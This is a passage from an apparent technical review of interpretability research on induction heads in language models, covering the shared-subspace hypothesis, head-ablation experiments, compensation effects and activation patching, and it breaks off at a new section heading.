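A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and many of them take part in copying. Even Singh and colleagues' small model formed several induction heads when they let it use all eight heads in its second layer. These induction heads used the output of three previous-token heads, each of which was enough on its own for at least one of the strongest induction heads to do better than chance. In a large model, each connected pair of heads could pass information through its own directions in the residual stream, or all the pairs could share the same directions.

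Song and colleagues propose that they use the same ones. Their common bridge representation hypothesis holds that, for a task that requires composition, the relevant earlier heads write their intermediate results into one low-dimensional subspace, and the relevant later heads read them from it. In the ideal case, there is a subspace $\mathcal V$ of the residual stream such that

$$\mathcal V=\operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j})=\operatorname{span}(W_{QK,k}^{\top})$$

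for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$. The first span contains everything that head $j$ can write. The second contains all the directions that affect the keys of head $k$. Song and colleagues do not expect the equality to hold exactly in a trained model.

They also give a simple model in which the hypothesis would hold approximately:

$$W_{OV,j}=VU^{\top}+\text{noise},\qquad W_{QK,k}=UV^{\top}+\text{noise}$$

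where $U$ and $V$ each have a small number of orthonormal columns. Leaving out the noise, the product $W_{QK,k}W_{OV,j}$ is $UU^{\top}$ for every pair of heads. An earlier head thus takes the part of a token's vector that lies in the span of $U$ and moves it into the bridge, and a later head compares it with the same part of the current token. Two tokens would be indistinguishable to this circuit if they differed only outside the span of $U$. Copying "any token" would therefore require $U$ to capture enough of each token's identity.

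To find the relevant heads in a pretrained model, Song and colleagues use 100 prompts, each with 25 random tokens followed by the same 25 tokens. They rank every head by its previous-token score and its induction score, then keep up to ten heads of each type that belong to a pair with a diagonal score of at least 2.3. In the simple model above, the diagonal score is about the square root of the number of bridge dimensions, so a perfect match in only six dimensions would pass. Across ten models, the procedure selected an average of about nine induction heads and seven previous-token heads per model.

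The selected pairs had much higher diagonal and subspace matching scores than pairs of random heads, but this does not show that the paired heads communicate. A head can only send information to heads in later layers. In GPT-2, one of the ten selected previous-token heads is in layer 9, and none of the ten selected induction heads is in a later layer. In Llama2-7B, one of the selected previous-token heads is in layer 15, and the last selected induction head is in layer 11. Neither of these previous-token heads can send information to any of the selected induction heads. If they also have high matching scores, this is evidence of a format shared across the model more than of particular connections, and the hypothesis is about the shared format.

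### Exchanging matrices between heads

If all the induction heads read from the same subspace in the same way, swapping QK matrices among them should have little effect. Song and colleagues shuffled the QK matrices among the selected induction heads and, in a separate version, replaced each one with the QK matrix of an unselected head. They did the same with the OV matrices of the previous-token heads. They then gave each model a random segment of tokens three times in a row and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct tokens in the third copy.

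Shuffling the matrices within the list lowered this probability only mildly, while replacing them with matrices from outside the list lowered it much more. Song and colleagues report similar results for three other tasks: indirect object identification, assigning objects to categories, and "fuzzy copying", in which the model repeats a list of words in capital letters. This evidence is causal because they changed the weights and saw the behavior change. It also supports a common format better than the scores do, because heads with private channels should stop working when they exchange matrices.

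The lists of heads show that the test is weak for some models. The list for Falcon-7B has only one previous-token head, so there was nothing to shuffle. Many recent models also save memory by giving several heads in a layer the same key matrix, and those heads must read their keys from the same subspace regardless of training. In Mistral-7B, groups of four heads share a key matrix, and the six selected induction heads belong to only two groups. In Falcon-7B, all the heads in a layer share one, and all ten selected induction heads are in the same layer. The result is more informative for models such as GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, in which each head has its own key matrix.

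### Keeping or removing the bridge

The other test estimates the subspace itself. Song and colleagues stack the QK matrices of the selected induction heads on top of each other and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that these matrices together read most strongly. The top $r$ directions form the columns of $V$, and their span is the estimated bridge subspace. They use 50 dimensions for GPT-2. For the other models, they use about one twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions, such as 200 of 4,096 in Llama2-7B.

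They then edit the quarter of all heads that have the highest induction scores, which in GPT-2 means 36 of 144, in one of two ways:

$$\text{keep: }W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}VV^{\top},\qquad \text{remove: }W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}(I-VV^{\top})$$

The "keep" edit lets these heads read their keys only from the bridge, while the "remove" edit lets them read only from everything else. Neither edit changes the OV matrices, so the edits affect where the heads attend but not what they copy from there.

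Keeping only the bridge lowered copying accuracy slightly, while removing it lowered accuracy heavily. The first result is more impressive because, in GPT-2, the edit removes 718 of the 768 directions that 36 heads use to choose where to attend, yet most of the copying ability remains. The other 50 directions must contain most of the information those heads need for this task.

The "remove" result is harder to interpret, because Song and colleagues do not compare it with removing the same number of directions chosen another way. They take the directions from the matrices they want to disrupt, and removing the strongest inputs of the induction heads would probably stop copying even if each head used its own separate subspace. In Falcon-7B this is almost certain. The shared key matrix of the ten selected heads can read at most 64 directions, and the estimated subspace has 220 dimensions, so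 it contains everything the heads can read. Edits to a subspace can also change behavior through directions that the model does not normally use, a problem better known from activation patching.

Neither test measures how the edits affect ordinary text or shows that the bridge explains OOD generalization in particular. Showing that would require making the same edits and comparing their effects on copying in familiar and unfamiliar text. Song and colleagues come closer when they remove whole heads and compare ordinary with symbolized prompts. On a conference poster from March 2025, they describe the bridge as "key to OOD generalization", but in their article they call the hypothesis "a general conjecture". They also write in the article that other mechanisms of composition may exist and that they have not explained how the bridge arises in training.

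### Subspaces shared between heads in other studies

Two studies from 2026 look for connections between heads in the weights of whole models. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the subspace a head writes to with the subspace from which a later head reads its keys. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^{2}\theta_i$$

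where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces and $m$ is the number of dimensions in each. In GPT-2, $m$ is 64. If the equality in the bridge hypothesis held exactly, the measure would be 64, while for random subspaces it would be about 5.3.

In a two-layer model, the overlap was large only between two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. In GPT-2, it was large between several previous-token heads and induction heads, but also between one other head in layer 4, which mostly attends to its own position, and the keys of many later heads. A large overlap therefore shows that one head could affect another, but not that it passes on the identity of the previous token. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters and made no interventions.

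Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection between components in seven models, using

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes, $R$ is the matrix with which another reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The average of $C^2$ for randomly oriented matrices is one divided by the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2, 55% of the connections through keys were well above this level and 34% were well below it. Better-than-random alignment is thus normal in a trained model. Song and colleagues were right to compare their selected heads with other heads of the same model instead of random matrices.

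Wang's strongest connections nevertheless include the expected one between previous-token and induction heads. For every induction head in GPT-2, the same previous-token head in layer 4 has the highest score for writing to the induction head's keys. This previous-token head also comes first in Song and colleagues' list for GPT-2, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it overlaps strongly with induction heads. The agreement is encouraging, although all three analyses use the same trained model.

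Selecting heads by their attention patterns seems to miss much of the mechanism. Wang grouped GPT-2's heads by the strength of their connections and found a group of 30 that contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Disabling all 30 removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on the second copy of a random block of tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups matched by size and layer. Disabling only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. In Singh and colleagues' small model, removing the strongest induction head also reduced performance by only about one percentage point, because the other induction heads compensated.

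Wang also found a subspace of only two dimensions that is essential for induction. Its two directions are those that, among the ten that heads share most, carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. The table compares deleting them from the residual stream with deleting two other pairs of directions: the two along which activations vary most, and the two that carry the most information about position. Each cell gives the share of the copying advantage that the deletion destroyed, followed by the rise in the model's loss on ordinary text, in nats.

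| Model | Wang's two directions | Largest variation in activations | Most information about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 31.3%, +0.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 2.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 2.0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 32.1%, +4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 87.9%, +6.5 |
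| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 68.1%, +9.3 |

Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the advantage in any of these models, so Wang's directions clearly matter, but this does not show that they matter for induction in particular. Deleting Wang's directions raises the loss of the Pythia models by 8 or 9 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models lose nearly all their ability to predict text, including their ability to copy. The evidence for a specific role in induction is stronger in GPT-2 and GPT-2-large, where the loss rises by 1.6 and 1.3 nats. Even a rise of 1.3 nats, however, divides the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token by almost four.

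Wang's two directions are also unlikely to be a smaller version of Song and colleagues' bridge. Wang chose them because they carry position and little information about tokens, whereas the bridge has to carry enough information about the previous token to distinguish it from thousands of others. Induction needs both position and token identity, and deleting either could stop copying, so we can't tell which one a subspace carried just from seeing that copying stops when it is deleted.

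Individual heads may not be the right units for this analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components that can extend over several heads, and finds that attention to the previous token is spread over more than one head. This is compatible with many heads sharing a subspace. Song and colleagues' procedure first ranks heads one at a time, so it could miss a head that contributes only a small part of the attention to the previous token.

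## Removing heads to test whether they are needed

A close match between the weights of two heads shows that they could work together, but a model may not rely on them for a given task. A more direct test is to disable the heads and measure how much worse the model does. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues ran this test on small models, but not on the large ones whose success on unfamiliar input needs explaining.

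### The evidence before removal in large models

Olsson and colleagues compared 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and rated each line of evidence themselves. The table gives their ratings for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as better prediction later in a text. This claim is harder to support than the claim that induction heads produce some in-context learning.

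| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Induction heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
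| The weights explain how the heads work | Weak | – | – |
| Small and large models develop alike | – | – | Analogy |

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. This suggests that the heads drive in-context learning, but a common cause could produce the same timing. A model might learn at that point to compose layers in general, which would make both induction and other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model to date the change from.

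They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. Each head received a trainable number $\alpha$, and its key at position $j$ became a mixture of two keys:

$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. A head can then match the current token with the token before each position, without any help from a previous-token head. One-layer models normally show no jump in in-context learning, but with this change they did, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. Induction therefore seems to be enough to produce the jump. A large model could still use other mechanisms as well.

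Removing heads gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because, apart from a rescaling, these models' final scores are the sum of their heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token, so removing a head subtracts its contribution. But in a model with MLPs, removing a head may shift a neuron's input so far that the neuron stops working, even if the head carried nothing relevant to the task.

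Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, at many points in training, making more than 50,000 removals in total. They estimate that the compute needed for a full set of removals grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model 100 times as large would need about 460 times as much. Removing a chosen set of heads all at once takes far less compute, and later studies tested large models this way.

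### What to put in place of a head's output

An experimenter who removes a head has to decide what the later layers will receive in place of its output.

| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the head | A state that never occurs in normal use |
| Mean | The head's average output on some reference text | An average that suits the reference text but not the task |
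| Resampled | The head's output on a different prompt | Wrong information that misleads later layers |
| Uniform attention | An equal blend of all positions so far | The head still copies, so part of its function survives |

Song and colleagues set the attention matrix of each removed head to zero. This makes the head's output zero, which an intact head can't normally do because its attention weights sum to one. If a head writes much the same vector on every prompt, the later layers will have adapted to that vector during training, and zeroing the head removes it along with any information about the task. The risk of removing a vector that later layers rely on is smaller for induction heads than for most others, because an induction head already adds almost nothing when it finds nothing to copy. The risk is greater when an experiment zeroes 50 heads at once.

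Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, replaced each head's output with its mean over 500 samples of written and spoken English, each 3,000 tokens long. This keeps the part of the output that is the same on every prompt. But they used these means on prompts made of letter patterns, where an average over English text may not be neutral.

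Resampling gives the later layers a vector that the head actually produces on another prompt. In an IOI prompt, a head that should copy "Matthew" might then copy a name from a different sentence. The model may fail because it received the wrong name, even though it would have answered correctly with no name. Uniform attention can instead remove too little of the head's effect. The average over all positions in the prompt still contains both names, so the head can still raise both names' scores, although it can no longer select between them.

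Removing a head can also change the attention patterns in later layers, so researchers must decide whether to allow those changes. In what Olsson and colleagues call a full ablation, the model recomputes everything after the removed head. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first record all the attention patterns in an intact run and then force the model to reuse them. Their main results use the second method, which isolates what a head contributes to the outputs of later heads. This method would badly underrate the importance of a previous-token head. In the sequence A B C A, removing that head erases the information that B followed A, yet the induction head would still attend to B because it reuses the recorded pattern. Song and colleagues let the model recompute its patterns, which is better for testing whether a whole mechanism survives.

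### Compensation by the rest of the model

A model may also make up for a missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. The experiments test the recall of facts, and they disable a layer by replacing its activations with those from other prompts.

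Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and later layers add 2 when it is removed. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 1, so the head looks a third as important as it is. Late MLP layers might contribute to this compensation. *The Hydra Effect* finds that these layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, so they may lower it less when removing the head has already reduced it.

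Redundancy has a similar effect, even if later layers don't respond to the removal. If two heads copy the same token and either is enough, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. Removing all the induction heads together largely avoids this problem, but other kinds of heads can still take over.

Compensation for removed heads may also be weaker on unfamiliar prompts. Backup mechanisms develop during training, so they may work well on ordinary names but poorly on symbols. Removing induction heads would then hurt performance more on symbolized prompts, even if the intact model used those heads equally on both kinds of prompt.

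### Choosing the heads and the comparison

Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it both attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence and raises that token's score. Song and colleagues, like Crosbie and Shutova, rank heads by attention alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends using attention alone by citing an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order, starting with those that copied least. Copying declined almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so a copying score does little to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

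In models with more than 16 layers, however, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend as induction heads do but lower the score of the token they attend to. The shortcut of ranking heads by attention will include these heads, even though removing them should make copying easier.

Both rankings use random tokens and ignore the tasks that the researchers later test. This is a strength because, if the researchers had picked the heads whose removal most damages a task, the damage from removing them would be unsurprising.

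The effect depends heavily on how many heads are removed. Crosbie and Shutova had Llama-3-8B label pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, after ten examples. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.2% when they removed the 1% of heads with the highest scores (about 10 heads), and to 69.4% when they removed 3%. If they had stopped at 1%, they might have concluded that the task hardly needs induction heads.

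Removing any heads can do some general damage to a model, so researchers also remove random heads for comparison. Song and colleagues draw their random heads from the entire model, using five random seeds. In a model with 1,024 heads, a random set of 50 will contain two or three of the top 50 induction heads on average, so removing it does slightly more damage than a control should. A more serious concern is that the random heads are not matched to the induction heads by layer. The ten induction heads selected in Falcon-7B, for example, all lie in one layer, while a random set of 50 is spread over 32 layers. Crosbie and Shutova take their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, in the same numbers, so differences between layers can't explain their results.

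Even a matched control may be a weak test. Crosbie and Shutova cite another result from Bansal and colleagues, who could remove up to 70% of the attention heads of a 66-billion-parameter model with little effect on many tasks. If most heads hardly matter, finding that removing a chosen set does more damage than removing random heads only shows that the chosen heads are among the minority that matter. A stricter control would be a set of other heads whose removal impairs the prediction of ordinary text equally.

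There are also only five seeds, so even if the induction heads were just another random set, removing them would do the most damage of the six sets one time in six. The argument therefore depends on how much more damage removing them does than removing the random sets.

### Ordinary and symbolized prompts after removal

Song and colleagues removed the top 50 induction heads from eight models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B, Falcon2-11B, OLMo-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B. This is about 5% of the heads in Llama2-7B and less than 3% in Falcon2-11B. They then tested each model on 100 prompts per task.

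Removing induction heads sharply reduced accuracy on symbolized IOI and symbolized categories, much more than removing random heads did. It had very little effect on the ordinary versions of the same tasks. Of the removal results, this contrast bears most directly on OOD generalization, because the two versions of each task differ mainly in the names or labels.

Song and colleagues suggest that models rely on memorized facts for the familiar prompts and combine those facts with induction heads for the unfamiliar ones. This explanation is plausible for the category task, since a model can recall that lettuce is a plant without any examples. One could test the explanation by giving the models ordinary questions with no examples.

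Memorization can't be the whole explanation for IOI. No memorized fact determines that Matthew receives the basketball, because in another prompt he might be the one who gives it. The model has to get the answer from the prompt, whether by the intended rule or by position. A model that still succeeds without its top 50 induction heads must have some other way of doing this for ordinary names. This fits Xu's result that disabling induction heads lowered three other models' scores on ordinary IOI by at most 3 percentage points.

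The contrast could also arise if the heads contribute equally to both versions. A model gets a multiple-choice question right whenever the correct option outscores the others, by any margin. Suppose the margins are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 on ordinary prompts and 2 on symbolized ones, and a standard deviation of 2 on both. Suppose removing the heads lowers every margin by 2.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
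|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 points |
| Symbolized prompts | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34 points |

The damage inside the model is identical, but the accuracy losses differ greatly. Removing random heads doesn't fully control for this, because it may lower the margins by less. Comparing changes in the margins would be a better test than comparing accuracies.

Induction heads may also help to spell the answer. A symbol string may take several tokens where a name takes one. Once the model has produced the first token of `@%`, it still has to produce the second, and an induction head can help by copying what followed the first token earlier in the prompt. When scoring requires every token to be correct, removing the heads could lower accuracy even if the model could still choose the right symbol. Testing with symbols that the tokenizer treats as single tokens would avoid this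 problem.

### Excess losses on word problems

Song and colleagues also removed heads from three models that were solving school mathematics questions, in the original GSM8K and in GSM8K-rand, the version with symbols and random numbers. For these tests they give accuracies at several levels of removal, which allows a closer comparison. Let $K$ be the number of heads removed. The excess loss is

$$E(K)=\text{accuracy without } K \text{ random heads}-\text{accuracy without the top } K \text{ induction heads}$$

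and induction heads matter more for unfamiliar input if $E$ is larger on GSM8K-rand than on GSM8K. The table gives the excess losses for the two larger models.

| Model and test | K = 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, GSM8K | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Llama2-70B, GSM8K-rand | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama3-70B, GSM8K | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
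| Llama3-70B, GSM8K-rand | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

With 100 heads removed, Llama2-70B has an excess loss of 0.31 on the ordinary questions and 0.27 on the symbolized ones. Song and colleagues used 100 questions per test, which gives an accuracy near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference of 0.04 is within sampling error. Llama2-70B clearly depends on these heads, but about as much for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones.

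As a share of the accuracy that remains after random removal, the excess loss is larger on GSM8K than on the symbolized questions of GSM8K-rand at every level of removal. With 250 heads removed, it is 98% on GSM8K and 87% on GSM8K-rand. The absolute gap at that level is larger on GSM8K-rand (0.66 against 0.49), but only because accuracy on GSM8K has already fallen to 0.01 and has almost no room to fall further.

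Llama3-70B behaves differently. With 150 heads removed, its excess loss is 0.03 on the ordinary questions and 0.37 on the symbolized ones, a gap far too large to be sampling error. At that level of removal, the model's dependence on these heads is specific to GSM8K-rand.

The gap may not be specific to unfamiliar symbols, because the shared templates of GSM8K-rand also give a model more chance to copy the plan of a solution. The gap also narrows as more heads are removed. The ordinary questions show a similar collapse one step later, between 150 and 200 heads, and at 250 heads the two excess losses are 0.36 and 0.43. The symbolized questions may therefore differ only in that their collapse comes after fewer heads are removed.

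With this many heads removed, some may also be heads that do little induction. Crosbie and Shutova found that in Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads put an average of at least 0.3 of their attention where an induction head should. If the share is similar in Llama3-70B, which has 5,120 heads, about 150 heads would meet that threshold, and those ranked between 150th and 250th might do very little induction.

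Llama2-7B provides less evidence because the intact model solves so few GSM8K questions that its excess loss there can hardly exceed 0.1. On GSM8K-rand, the excess loss peaks at 0.15 with 20 heads removed. Removing random heads hurts this small model more. Removing 50 lowers its accuracy on GSM8K-rand from 0.29 to 0.16, whereas removing 250 from Llama3-70B lowers accuracy by only 2 points.

Song and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions depend on copying because a model has to reuse its intermediate results. In the problem about logs, it has to copy the number from each kind of tree into the final sum. Familiar and unfamiliar questions require this copying equally, which would account for the Llama2-70B result. It also means induction heads can be necessary for an ordinary task, so the robustness seen on ordinary IOI and category prompts does not extend to all familiar input.

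### Other models and independent tests

To test whether model size matters, Song and colleagues removed induction heads from eight models in the Pythia series, which range from 36 million to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. The task was fuzzy copying, from lower case into capitals. Accuracy fell consistently in every model as they removed more heads. However, removing the same number of heads takes away a much larger share of a small model's heads. Ten heads are 21% of the 48 in each of the two smallest models, but 1% of the 1,024 in the largest. The result shows that models of different sizes depend on induction heads for this task, but it doesn't compare familiar with unfamiliar text.

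Crosbie and Shutova ran the most detailed independent test, on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One of their tasks is to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. Another uses the same labels for pairs of words, one label for a fruit with an animal and the other for a piece of furniture with a profession. The examples in a prompt never pair the query's first word with a word from the same category, so literal copying alone won't solve this task. The table gives accuracies in percent after ten examples.

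| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Guessing gives 50%, so Llama-3-8B loses nearly all its ability on the letter task. InternLM2-20B keeps much more, and on word pairs it loses only 6.5 points with 3% of its heads removed. These losses were measured using mean ablation, with controls matched by layer. Song and colleagues also found large losses in Llama-3-8B when they zeroed heads. Zeroing is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the losses they found, although the two studies use different tasks.

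Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout, which left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as itself. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to 1% of the heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing them did. In InternLM2-20B, doing it to 3% of the heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, well below the 72.5% after removal.

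They take this as evidence that the heads depend on the induction pattern. The result connects the losses to where the heads attend, which removal can't do. But every label in the prompt follows a colon, so the block also prevents the heads from reading any earlier label from the final colon, regardless of how they would have found it. The greater damage in InternLM2-20B may occur because a blocked head must still attend to other tokens and can write misleading information, while a removed head would write only its average.

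The experiments on standard language tasks measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none, which helps to distinguish in-context learning from general ability at the task. In Llama-3-8B, removing induction heads equal to 1% of all heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% on SUBJ, a test of whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, which tests the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On ETHOS, a test of hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads from this model did not reduce the improvement considerably more than removing random heads.

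These tasks used ordinary labels such as "Yes" and "No", so induction heads can matter for familiar prompts too. When "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the labels, removing 1% of the heads lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by around 20 percentage points on the three tasks it could still do. The ordinary category task was probably robust because the model can already classify items such as lettuce, so the examples contribute little.

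*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger effect on artificial sequences of tokens. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it can do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference in any of the three models.

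### What a loss or its absence supports

If removing a set of heads does much more damage than a well-matched control, the intact model probably uses something those heads write, but the damage does not show what it is. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their largest model that copies repeated random tokens, and so counts as an induction head, but also matches abstract patterns. Given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Another such head helps with translation. Removing heads like these takes away both literal copying and looser matching. The symbolized category task needs looser matching, because "lettuce" has to match "celery". Lower performance on that task after removal is therefore weak evidence that a rule for copying any token explains the model's success.

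Song and colleagues removed induction heads but not previous-token heads, although their explanation depends on composition between the two. If previous-token heads supply information that induction heads need, removing the previous-token heads should cause similar losses on the same symbolized prompts.

Removing heads also cannot rule out other mechanisms, as Crosbie and Shutova note, because it disables only the part the experimenter chose. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* and the 3-billion-parameter model that stayed above chance suggest that other parts do contribute.

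We can conclude even less when removing heads doesn't reduce performance. The model may not use the heads, but it may also have a backup, enough margin to absorb the damage, or other induction heads that the experiment left in place. Llama3-70B illustrates the last two possibilities. Removing 100 of its heads didn't reduce performance on either set of mathematics questions, but removing 200 reduced it on both.

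Replacing a head's attention with an idealized version can test the rule the head is thought to follow. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes doing this in two-layer models, in a comment published with the article by Olsson and colleagues. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Even in these very small models, the extended rule leaves about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes unexplained, and deleting the head removes that quarter too.

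## Patching activations to test what heads carry

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another. If the model's answer then shifts toward the one that fits the second prompt, the head's output probably carries something that differs between the two prompts. Removing the head can show that the model depends on it, but not what information it passes on.

### The basic experiment

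A patching experiment on IOI could go as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and store its activations. The correct completion is "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". The correct completion is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a head's output at the last token, with the stored one from the clean run. The model recomputes everything that comes after it.

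The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score (or logit) of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch then recovers

$$\frac{2.5-(-1)}{4-(-1)}=0.70$$

of the gap. The shares of different heads need not add up to 1. If one head passes its information to another, patching either of them may recover 0.70.

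Recovering a large share of the effect is informative only if the patched activation is a small part of the model. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always recovers the full effect, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone.

Patching also cannot show whether a head carries information that the two prompts share. Both prompts here describe one person giving another a drink. A head that detects such sentences would have the same output in both runs, so patching it would have no effect even if the model's answer depended on that head.

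### Patching one connection, or every head at once

Path patching tests a single connection between components. To test whether a previous-token head supplies the keys of an induction head, an experimenter changes the previous-token head's output, keeps the other heads' outputs fixed, and records the induction head's resulting keys. The experimenter then runs the model again, replacing only the induction head's keys with the recorded ones. Any change in the answer must come through this connection. This tests the connection more directly than comparing the two heads' weights.

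Patching is slow because each head needs its own run. Gemma-2 9B, a model from Google, has 672 heads, and testing the connection from each of them to a single target takes about two hours on one graphics processor with 100 short prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. If $m$ is the logit difference and $a$ is an activation, the estimated effect of patching $a$ is

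$$\Delta m\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top}\,\nabla_a m$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which often fails for attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the patch moves the score of the right position, relative to the other, from −5 to 5. Its attention weight rises by 0.99, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.07. Researchers therefore do better to use attribution patching to shortlist heads, then confirm the shortlist with exact patches.

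### How the setup changes the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warn that patching results depend on choices such as how to corrupt the prompt and which metric to use.

The choice of corruption determines what the experiment tests. Swapping the giver's name tests how the model identifies the recipient. Adding random noise to the names' vectors also destroys the information that they are names, and it may put the model in a state that no real text produces. This matters particularly for OOD prompts, on which the model's activations may already be unusual. The best way to find out what a head carries on a symbolized prompt would be to use symbols in both prompts and change only which symbol is repeated. Patching from an ordinary prompt into a symbolized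 one would mix the effect of the answer with the effect of the symbols, and the tokens might not be in matching positions.

The same patch can give different results under different metrics. The table applies three metrics to the example above, treating the two names as the only possible answers.

| Metric | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.70 |
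| Probability of "Mary" | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| "Mary" scores higher (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Accuracy does not measure partial effects. If three heads each contribute a third of what is needed to change an answer, patching them one at a time may never change it.

The direction of patching also matters. The experimenter can put clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer, or corrupted activations into a clean run to see what destroys it. Consider two heads that both carry the relevant information:

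| How the model uses the two heads | Patching one clean output into the corrupted run | Patching one corrupted output into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Full recovery | No loss |
| The model needs both | No recovery | Full loss |

Corrupting induction heads one at a time therefore has the same weakness as removing them one at a time. As the table shows, a head can carry the information and still have no effect when patched alone. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere, but this doesn't follow.

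### Off-by-one addition

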